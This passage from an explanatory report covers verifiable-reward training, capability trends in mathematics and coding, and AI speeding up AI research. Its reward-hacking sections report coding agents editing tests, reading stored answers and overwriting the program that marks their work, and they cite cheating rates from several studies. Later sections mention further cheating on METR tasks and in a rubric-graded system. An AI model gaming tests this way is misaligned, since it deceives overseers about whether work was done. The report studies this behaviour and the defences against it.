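The collapse came as the reward suddenly rose. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question. Because the reward was based on agreement between answers, these identical answers earned the full reward, as they had for Pu and colleagues' unfiltered solver.

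Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to avoid or delay the collapse. A developer can set aside 1% of the problems with their true answers and stop training when the model's score on them peaks. The votes can also come from a fixed copy of the starting model, which kept training stable and gave similar results. This makes the loop safer, but the votes no longer get better as the model improves. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse.

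An outside check helps more. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, majority answers counted only if they came with a proof that Lean accepted. Across nine tests, models trained this way did almost exactly as well as those trained with the true answers.

### Reward hacking in programming

Besides finding gaps in the tests, a programming agent may be able to edit them, read a stored answer or change how the computer measures speed. How often agents cheat varies greatly between models and tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploits in 13.9% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's runs but in none of Claude Sonnet 4.5's or Claude Opus 4.5's. The two Claude models completed more than 86% of the tasks without cheating. A test of 13 leading models in Gupta and Joshi's survey found rates from 0% to 22.3%.

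*BenchShield* (2026) reports reward hacking in 314 of 456 agent runs, or 69%. This rate describes only the runs in that study. The agents usually did some real work before cheating, so inspecting the environment before each run and the answer after it would not have caught them.

Agents can also discover a loophole while they work. In the text games of *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models often played several games before finding one. After using it once, they almost always used it again.

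In training, the consequences can be much worse. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which a small Microsoft model, Phi-4-mini, could overwrite the program that marked its work. By the end, it cheated in 99.9% of attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems. Researchers then found a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied cheating, and reduced the reward for attempts that showed it strongly. Cheating fell to 24.9% of attempts, and the model solved 12.0% of the problems.

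Better tests and more secure environments can remove many loopholes. In one set of tool-using tasks, closing them cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the success rate. In another case, an automated process repaired nine of 11 faulty programming tasks for a total of $3.60. But when language models wrote new tests for software repairs, 61.9% of the tests wrongly rejected the correct repair. Adding such tests reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

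A loophole in the tests does not always harm training. In one training run, incomplete tests raised the reward by 8.4 points but did not affect accuracy measured with better tests. The model had not learned to write more of the wrong programs that passed the incomplete tests.

### Whether the gains spread

Most work has no easy, reliable check. Training on mathematics and programming could still make a model better at such work, if the model learns general skills such as planning and correcting its own mistakes.

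Cheng and colleagues tested their Qwen and Gemma models on 14 tasks outside mathematics, before and after training both on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. On eight of the 14 tasks, one model's score rose and the other's fell. The table shows some of the results.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3% | 66.1% | 69.3% | 65.0% |
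| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4% | 47.3% | 38.1% | 35.9% |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0% | 63.5% | 76.5% | 68.1% |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9% | 22.7% | 43.3% | 52.6% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2% | 59.6% | 69.3% | 68.1% |

Both models got worse at following instructions and recognising invented facts, and did worse on two safety tests. One weakness of the comparison is that Qwen was a base model, while Gemma had already learned to follow instructions. Some of Qwen's gains may come from learning to give a clear answer.

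Cheng and colleagues' theory explains how the same training can help one model and harm another. In their simplified account, long training keeps only the strategies that work on the most related training problems, and leaves their relative frequencies unchanged. Suppose mathematics training favours strategies A and B, while a new task needs A or C, and D works for neither. One model starts by using A 30% of the time, B 10%, C 10% and D 50%. After training, it uses A 75% of the time and B 25%, so its success rate on the new task rises from 40% to 75%. Another model starts by using A 10% of the time, B 30%, C 50% and D 10%. Its success rate falls from 60% to 25%, because training removes C, the strategy it used most.

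A wider mix of training problems helps on some tasks. Adding 5,000 programming problems raised Qwen's planning score from 66.1% to 72.1%, but its instruction-following score fell further, to 56.7%. Imitating worked solutions from a larger Qwen model caused much more forgetting. Gemma got worse on all 14 tasks, and its score for using tools fell from 43.3% to 9.3%. Such forgetting is a possible drawback of using a stronger model's solutions to teach abilities that reinforcement learning cannot reach.

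Toby Ord argued in June 2026 that AI progress on work that is hard to check follows a lower curve than progress on mathematics and programming. If the lower curve is just as steep, the same progress will come later, but if it is flatter, the gap will keep widening.

New frontier models have improved at many kinds of work at once, including work that no program can mark. These gains are evidence for the opposing argument, but practice on checkable problems may not have caused them, because developers also change the base model between releases and pay lawyers, doctors and other experts to write tasks and judge answers. Cheng and colleagues' experiment isolates the effect of the training much better, but it covered only two fairly small models and 200 training steps. A developer with a broader mix of tasks might avoid much of the forgetting, but it would first have to measure how much its model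 forgets.

### Grading by written criteria

Developers can also extend the loop by giving a judge model a list of specific criteria, called a rubric. The model may be poor at deciding whether an essay on a bridge collapse is good, but it can probably tell whether the essay names the part that failed. The reward is the share of criteria the answer meets.

Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, had a model write both the tasks and the criteria. The system uses three copies of the same model:

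1. The challenger reads a Wikipedia article and writes a task based on it, such as a long answer, a summary or a plan.
2. The judge, which never changes, reads the article and writes the criteria.
3. The solver attempts the task without seeing the article, but can search for information.
4. The judge marks the solver's answers. The solver earns more for meeting more criteria, and the challenger earns most when the average score is 50%.

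The judge can be useful even though it is no more capable than the solver, because it has seen the article. After three rounds, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters improved their average scores on eight open-ended tests from 24.4 to 34.8, from 37.7 to 43.1 and from 30.7 to 38.5. Two of them did better than copies trained on about 9,000 prompts from existing collections. All three also improved at short factual questions, which they had not been trained on.

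The third round added between 0.6 and 1.8 points, less than either earlier round. The challenger and the solver each trained for only 20 steps per round, so the experiment gives little evidence about where improvement would stop. Another language model, which may have its own biases, marked the open-ended tests.

Kwan and colleagues had to block two forms of reward hacking. The challenger wrote generic tasks unrelated to the article until the researchers added a filter, and the solver wrote longer and longer answers until they penalised length. They also found that the main limit was the model's ability to write good criteria, not its ability to apply them.

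Criteria can fail even when the judge applies them correctly. Gupta and Joshi describe training on medical questions with a weak judge and a strong one. Of the criteria that the weak judge newly counted as met during training, the share it got wrong rose from 39% to 65%. The strong judge showed no such trend. But when other judges compared the answers without using the criteria, they preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% of prompts, because the criteria had left out something those judges valued.

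### Turning open-ended work into a checkable task

*From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) turns writing into a game with a known answer. Several copies of a model summarise a text, but one copy, the "spy", gets a version with key passages hidden. All the copies then read one another's summaries and vote on which one is the spy. The software chose the spy, so it can check each vote exactly.

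Voters earn a reward for identifying the spy, and writers for avoiding suspicion. Suppose there are five players, and the spy gets three votes and another player gets two. The four ordinary players average half a vote each. With equal weights in the reward formula, the spy scores −2.5, the wrongly suspected player −0.875 and the other three +1.125 each. The scores add up to zero, so a writer gains only by doing better than the others.

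An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way had a win rate of 75.4% on summaries and 77.3% on creative writing. The software can verify who the spy is, but not which summary is best. A writer's reward still depends on other copies' judgments, and a summary full of small details might avoid suspicion without being useful. The game is a good test of whether a text leaves out important information, but a weaker test of qualities such as style or originality.

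*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses neither a checker nor a judge. One model writes a question and a hint, and a second answers with and without the hint. The second model then learns to prefer the answer it gave with the hint. Its score rose by up to 3.74 points on AlpacaEval, a test of answers to general questions, and by up to 5.21 points on the 2025 AIME, equivalent to fewer than two of the 30 problems. The method assumes that hints usually improve answers, so the model would learn something false from a persuasive but mistaken hint.

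### When the result takes months

Some work has an objective outcome that arrives too late to use in training. A business plan may take a year to succeed or fail. Eight-hour programming tasks have the same problem, but the delay here is far longer. If every update had to wait six months for new results, 1,000 updates would take 500 years.

A developer could use past decisions whose outcomes are known, but the model's pre-training data may include those outcomes, and the records rarely show what would have happened if people had chosen differently. A developer could also reward an early sign of success. But a model that sets prices and is rewarded for the first week's sales could learn to offer discounts that lose money over the year.

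Gupta and Joshi found audits of the checkers used for long tasks, but no studies of how those checkers affect training. Research ideas are also hard to judge, because months of experiments may pass before anyone knows whether an idea was good.

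## The record in mathematics and programming

Models have improved greatly in mathematics and programming since 2024, but it is less clear whether the pace is steady and how much of the improvement is due to learning from checked attempts.

### Mathematics, from competitions to open problems

In July 2024, two Google DeepMind programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six new problems, enough for gold. They worked in ordinary language and within the students' time limit.

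Soon afterwards, models came close to full marks on tests of research-level mathematics. The best score on Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath, was about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 88%, according to LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. In September, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

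In percentage points, progress slowed from about 7.5 a month to about 3. Under the educational-testing formula for ability and difficulty, it sped up slightly, from 0.45 units a month to 0.57. Neither comparison is reliable, because the test changed and a single extra problem makes a big difference so close to 100%.

Unsolved problems are a better guide in one respect, since their answers can't be in the training data. In 2025, Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried 67 mathematical problems on AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to write programs and selects which to keep by an automatic score. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it slightly improved on the best known result for 23 problems and matched it for 36. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months.

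The results of 2026 were much larger. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a long-held belief about a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946: if you place *n* points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Nine points in a 3×3 grid give 12 such pairs, and mathematicians had believed that the best arrangements of many points looked roughly like square grids. Marcus (2026), who is often critical of such claims, called the result "clearly impressive" in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*. Mathematicians from several institutions checked the proof, and nine of them wrote a companion paper. The exact maximum is still unknown.

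That week, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues described an agent that proposes proofs and checks them in Lean. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) reports that it had solved nine open Erdős problems. On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results on problems open for at least a decade, each with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. Lean can confirm that an argument is valid but not that it is new, and two mathematicians recognised their own arguments in OpenAI's proofs, without citations, according to Vidmar's *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000* (2026).

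The next large result came on 8 September, when OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. The company had started an unreleased model on the problem a week earlier, using roughly 10,000 agents at a cost of "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). That is at least 10,000 times the $200 cost of each August result. OpenAI later published the proof with a Lean version. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the published claim is narrower than the announcement, and that OpenAI won't claim the million-dollar prize for the problem.

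### What people contributed to the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that the important zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers all lie on one line. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased Claude model had raised the known minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution. Levent Alpöge released his proof about three months later.

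Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, guided Claude for months. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began in an easier area of mathematics, then steered the work towards another where he hoped to combine two ideas, and he credits Claude with a key suggestion near the end. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays a contrast with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. So models can now settle many open problems without an expert's guidance, but Claude had a great deal of it on the hardest problem on this list.

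Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. On the day volunteers certified it, a mathematician posted another man's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in the draft.

Two more proofs followed on 23 November, first from Anthropic and then from OpenAI. They concern VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about how many additions and multiplications a calculation needs. The determinant of a 2×2 table of numbers with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d* is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. Computers can compute large determinants efficiently. The new proofs establish that no formula-like procedure of additions and multiplications can compute large permanents efficiently, because the number of steps grows too fast. AI wrote both proofs, and both have Lean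 versions, as Scott Aaronson explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

### Programming tests and a large rewrite

Percentage scores on programming tests also have little room left to rise. When OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, it reported a score of 33% for GPT-4o. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 81% for Claude Opus 4.5. Some faulty fixes pass the benchmark's tests, so small differences between high scores mean little.

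Newer comparisons also measure the cost or time of each task. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored seven points higher on an index of coding tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier. Astra cost $7.09 a task, about 15% more than Sol and about 40% less than Claude Fable 5.1, which got the same score as Astra. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, OpenAI reported that Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes a task and Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes, so the higher score did not depend on giving the newer model more time.

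GitHub used AI to rebuild the software that runs its Copilot coding agent, producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust code in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that one engineer led most of the work with support from a team, and that he estimated it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. The AI cost about $120,000, or 15 cents a line. A rewrite is unusually easy to check because engineers can compare the new program's behaviour with the old one's, whereas they have no such reference when deciding what a new product should do.

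### How long a task can models complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a scale without a maximum in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gave the tasks to models. For each model, METR fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, which we can write as

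chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* were 2 hours and *b* were 1, the model would complete 80% of half-hour tasks, 67% of one-hour tasks, and 33% of four-hour tasks.

The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the model works, and models are usually several times faster than people when they succeed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed knew nothing about the projects beforehand, so their times are closer to a new contractor's than to an experienced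 employee's.

| Released | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about a working week |

The later figures are much less certain. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the set contained few tasks that the model could not do. METR called anything above 16 hours unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), has much longer tasks, but most of the times for humans to complete them are estimates. The figure for Astra comes from this update, which Faisal (2026) summarises in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.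 Cheating adds to the uncertainty. On the previous set's tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

Even so, the growth has been faster than Cotra, an informed forecaster, expected. In January 2026, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, and she put only a 20% chance on more than about 40. Astra reached 40 hours, the length of a working week, in September.

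The usual summary of this growth is the doubling time. METR (2026) put it at about 196 days over all models since 2019. For models since 2023, it was 165 days on the original tasks and 131 on a larger set. METR later revised the 131-day estimate to 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days, equivalent to growth of 5 to 11 times a year. The November update gives 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This is the shortest estimate yet, but it lies within the earlier interval, so it may not mean that growth has sped up.

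The estimated doubling time also depends on which models are compared. The increase from 5 hours with Opus 4.5 to 40 hours with Astra is three doublings in nine and a half months, or one every 3.2 months. Starting from Opus 4.6 instead gives a doubling time of about four months.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the calculation with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. The horizons could all be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, yet the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if the error grew with task length, as could happen if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks. He did not have the data to test this.

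Lengthening tasks by the same factor can also add different amounts of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models' time horizons had passed 30 minutes by 2025. If horizons have kept doubling at the same rate since then, each doubling has probably required a larger gain in ability than before.

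### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one index, using the kind of formula used to score educational tests. A test that every leading model passes stops affecting the comparison, and a harder one can replace it. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

| Released | Model | Index |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
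| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |

The best score rose by 6 points a year among models without a reasoning stage and has risen by 14 points a year among those with one. The faster rate shows no sign of changing. The best score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 14.9 from GPT-5 to Fable 5. No model released by mid-August 2026 had beaten Fable 5, so the record was then about two points below the trend line, well within the usual scatter.

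Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves by fitting each to early data and checking how well it predicted the following months. The index, METR's horizons and a combined mathematics score all showed faster progress than a single straight line would predict. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions overall. Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted nearly as well, so the data do not rule out continuing acceleration.

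There is a hint of a more recent speed-up in unreleased models. For an assessment in November 2026, METR studied Anthropic's own version of the index and found a trend of about 29 points a year. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and thought they fitted a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope about 1.6 times as steep as before. The two versions of the index may use different scales, and Globaia notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. For public models, the best description is that progress sped up around the end of 2024 and has been fairly steady since.

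Ord's estimate of how much computing further reinforcement learning requires could be right even though the index has kept rising. Developers' computing budgets have grown so quickly that log-linear returns could still produce a steady rise over time.

### Dividing the credit

Reinforcement learning is an obvious explanation for the change at the end of 2024, which coincided with the first reasoning models. But Epoch AI points out that developers also began using more inference compute and having models write out their reasoning at about the same time. Separating these causes requires pairs of models that differ in only one respect, and the index contains several that come close.

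| Comparison | Main difference | Gain in index points |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning, and longer answers | about 7 |
| Qwen3-235B, Instruct to Thinking (July 2025) | Training to reason at length | about 6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash to Flash Thinking | Training to reason at length | about 1 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | Larger pre-training run | about 8 |
| o3, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 to their Pro versions | More inference compute | 0.5 to 3 |

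The two DeepSeek models share a base model, and the gain between them is more than a year's progress at the earlier rate. R1 also writes far more before it answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Results from the Pro versions suggest that extra thinking alone adds less, at least for a model that already reasons at length. The GPT-4.5 result shows that a larger base model could bring a similar gain without a reasoning stage, although OpenAI changed other things as well. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the smallest gains could be noise, but the Pro version was ahead in all four pairs.

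All this concerns the initial step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model. The 26-point rise from o1-mini to Fable 5 came afterwards, and no public comparison separates the effects of reinforcement learning and better base models. Both can improve a model. Cursor's coding model kept improving on the same base when the company used 20 times as much reinforcement learning, and Khatri and colleagues' larger base model raised the performance ceiling by ten points with the same training recipe.

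Very large increases in reinforcement learning have not produced sudden leaps. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt wrote that such increases might have pushed METR's time horizon to eight hours by August 2025. Instead, he saw progress perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours, and a model passed eight hours about six months later.

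Comparing tasks that developers have and have not trained for can also help reveal the effect of checkable training. In Epoch AI's analysis, one of the four measures, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five chances to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent training has not focused on such conditions, which may explain the result. However, the analysis had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, so it could have missed a modest change.

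The gap is wider on judgement tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 did reach "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard for an employee.

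*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published on work inside their companies. At 80% reliability, models could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, while the extrapolations were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. If that continued, models would be improving more slowly on ordinary research work, as well as lagging behind the trend. However, four months is a short time to measure a growth rate, and the companies measured tasks differently from METR.

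One would expect this pattern if training on checkable answers caused much of the gain, since a larger base model alone should help more evenly. But there are other possible explanations. Developers have also bought a great deal of human-made material for programming, and tools and teams of agents work better in subjects with good automatic checks because they can test their work and try again. No one has published a comparison of the same model with and without that human-made material. Nor has anyone reported what one agent could have done on the Navier–Stokes proof with the same budget as 10,000 agents.

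Laboratories already have the data to check whether their reinforcement learning runs are levelling off. They could plot scores against reinforcement learning compute for one base model, with a fixed limit on answer length. They rarely publish such plots, and each new release changes the base model, the problems and the method together. Scores could therefore rise steadily from one release to the next even if every training run had levelled off.

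## Whether better models speed up the making of their successors

Each new release depends on a better base model, new problems and improved methods. Until recently, people did nearly all the work of producing these, but models now do a growing share. If each better model shortens the time needed to make the next, improvement compounds.

A model can supply training material for its successor by writing problems, judging answers, or finding solutions that an older model could not, as Branwen expected of o1. It can also help with the research, for example by writing training code, building environments, running experiments and suggesting better methods.

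### A simple model of compounding

Suppose researchers raise ability in equal steps. Each step multiplies the speed of research by *g*, because a better model helps more. The next step needs *h* times as much research as the one before, because researchers have already used the easier ideas. Then

time for the next step = time for this step × h / g

The table shows how many months each step takes if the first takes 12.

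| *g* | *h* | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 12 | 16 | 21.3 | 28.4 | 37.9 |
| 1 (no help from AI) | 2 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 |

When *g* is above *h*, the steps get shorter. In the top row, infinitely many of them would fit into 48 months, so the growth curve approaches a vertical line. When *g* equals *h*, the extra help offsets the extra difficulty and progress stays steady. When *g* is below *h*, progress slows, although the help still cuts the fifth step from 16 years to about three. Evidence that AI speeds up research is therefore not enough to show that improvement compounds, because the help also has to grow faster than the difficulty.

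The same arithmetic applies to training material. Suppose a model solves problems at one level once in 100 attempts and problems at the next level once in 10,000. A solution at the harder level takes 100 times as many attempts, so *h* is 100. If training on the easier level raises the success rate on harder problems to 1 in 100, *g* is also 100, and the next round takes as many attempts as the last. If the rate rises only to 1 in 1,000, the next round takes ten times as many.

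Limited computing power can slow progress, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Suppose the first step in the top row, with *g* at 2 and *h* at 1.5, consists of six months of thinking and programming and six months of experiments, and better models speed up only the thinking and programming. If the developer never adds chips and each step needs 1.5 times as many experiments as the last, the five steps take 12, 13.5, 16.9, 22.8 and 32.3 months, whereas they would get shorter if better models sped up the experiments too.

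If the developer adds enough chips to keep the experiments at six months per step, the steps take 12, 10.5, 9.4, 8.5 and 7.9 months, and no step can take less than six. Even this speedup requires buying chips faster and faster, because each 50% increase has to arrive sooner than the last.

The parts of a process that have not sped up limit how fast the whole can go, which programmers know as Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that once Claude was writing most of the company's code, human review became a bottleneck.

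### METR's study of Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic. A small team spent 11 weeks studying the company for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on training compute, staff numbers, the use of AI, and test scores, including those of unreleased models.

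METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate is based largely on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

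Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

The result depends a good deal on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models' scores alone could be explained by a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, with the same rate of progress before and after. The unreleased models' scores make that explanation much less plausible.

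METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. AI's effect would then be smaller than "twice as fast" might suggest. If progress went from 1 unit a year to 2 and AI supplied 0.8 of the extra unit, Anthropic would have made 1.2 units without it, so AI would have multiplied the pace by about 1.7. With METR's lower figure of 1.4 and the same share, AI would have multiplied it by about 1.3.

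Outsiders cannot check the 80%. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed material included estimates of how quickly Anthropic's algorithms were improving and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR disclosed that one member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

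The result surprised people who were well placed to predict it, which is one reason to take it seriously. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

The result also bears on a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which is reached when progress runs, plausibly because of AI, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Anthropic told investors in the autumn that it might "imminently" reach this threshold. Cotra thinks the company has already passed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

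### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, argues from a three-step calculation that AI must speed up researchers by much more than it speeds up progress.

Progress comes from more training compute and from better software, meaning algorithms and training methods that get more out of the same compute. AI speeds up the software. If each normally contributes one unit of progress a year, doubling total progress from 2 units to 4 while compute still contributes 1 means tripling software's contribution, from 1 to 3. If software normally contributes two-thirds of progress, its contribution has to rise by a factor of 2.5. To allow for uncertainty about the size of the effect, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

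Better software, in turn, takes both researchers' work and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

speed of software progress = √(research work × experiment compute)

If experiment compute grows no faster than before, making software progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much research work. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to keep up the new pace. Allowing for several months of this, Cotra estimates that the speed-up needed today is about tenfold. She compares it to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would get in one another's way.

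Anthropic's staff have informally estimated the speed-up at about 12 times, which agrees well with Cotra's figure. But her figure depends heavily on assuming that research work and experiments matter equally. If research work counted for two-thirds and experiments for one-third, making software progress two to three times as fast would take only 2.8 to 5.2 times as much work.

Her formula also implies a milder slowdown when compute is fixed. Doubling the amount of research work makes progress only √2, or about 1.41, times as fast. If *h* is 1.5, each step would then take about 6% longer than the last. The steps would get shorter only if *g* exceeded the square of *h*, which is 2.25 here.

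### What researchers report, and what a stopwatch shows

Estimates of how much AI helps individual people vary enormously.

| People and period | How they measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source developers, early 2025 | Timing tasks with and without AI | Tasks took 19% longer with AI |
| Some of the same developers, later study | Timing tasks | 18% less time |
| Newly recruited developers, later study | Timing tasks | 4% less time |
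| Respondents to a METR survey, 2026 | Own estimate of speed | 3 times |
| Respondents to the same survey | Own estimate of value | 1.4 to 2 times |
| 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, March 2026 | Own estimate of output | About 4 times |
| Anthropic staff, autumn 2026 | Informal estimates | About 12 times |

The timed results come from METR (2026). Both later results are compatible with no effect, since their confidence intervals extend to a 9% increase in time. METR nonetheless thinks the tools probably sped developers up by late 2025. The experiment had lost some developers and tasks, and the speed-up could have been much larger for those. The developers were also working on open-source software with older models, so the results are weak evidence of what Anthropic's staff could do with an unreleased model a year later.

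People's own estimates have different problems. METR (2026) expects that gains in speed usually overstate gains in value, since people may use AI to do more work that matters less. It also has tentative reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. In a separate review, METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks exactly what question produced the fourfold figure and how long people spent answering it. Anthropic itself thought the true gain in March was somewhat lower.

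Counting code avoids relying on people's own estimates. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculates that an eightfold increase implies that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that each line is as good and as concise as one from before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

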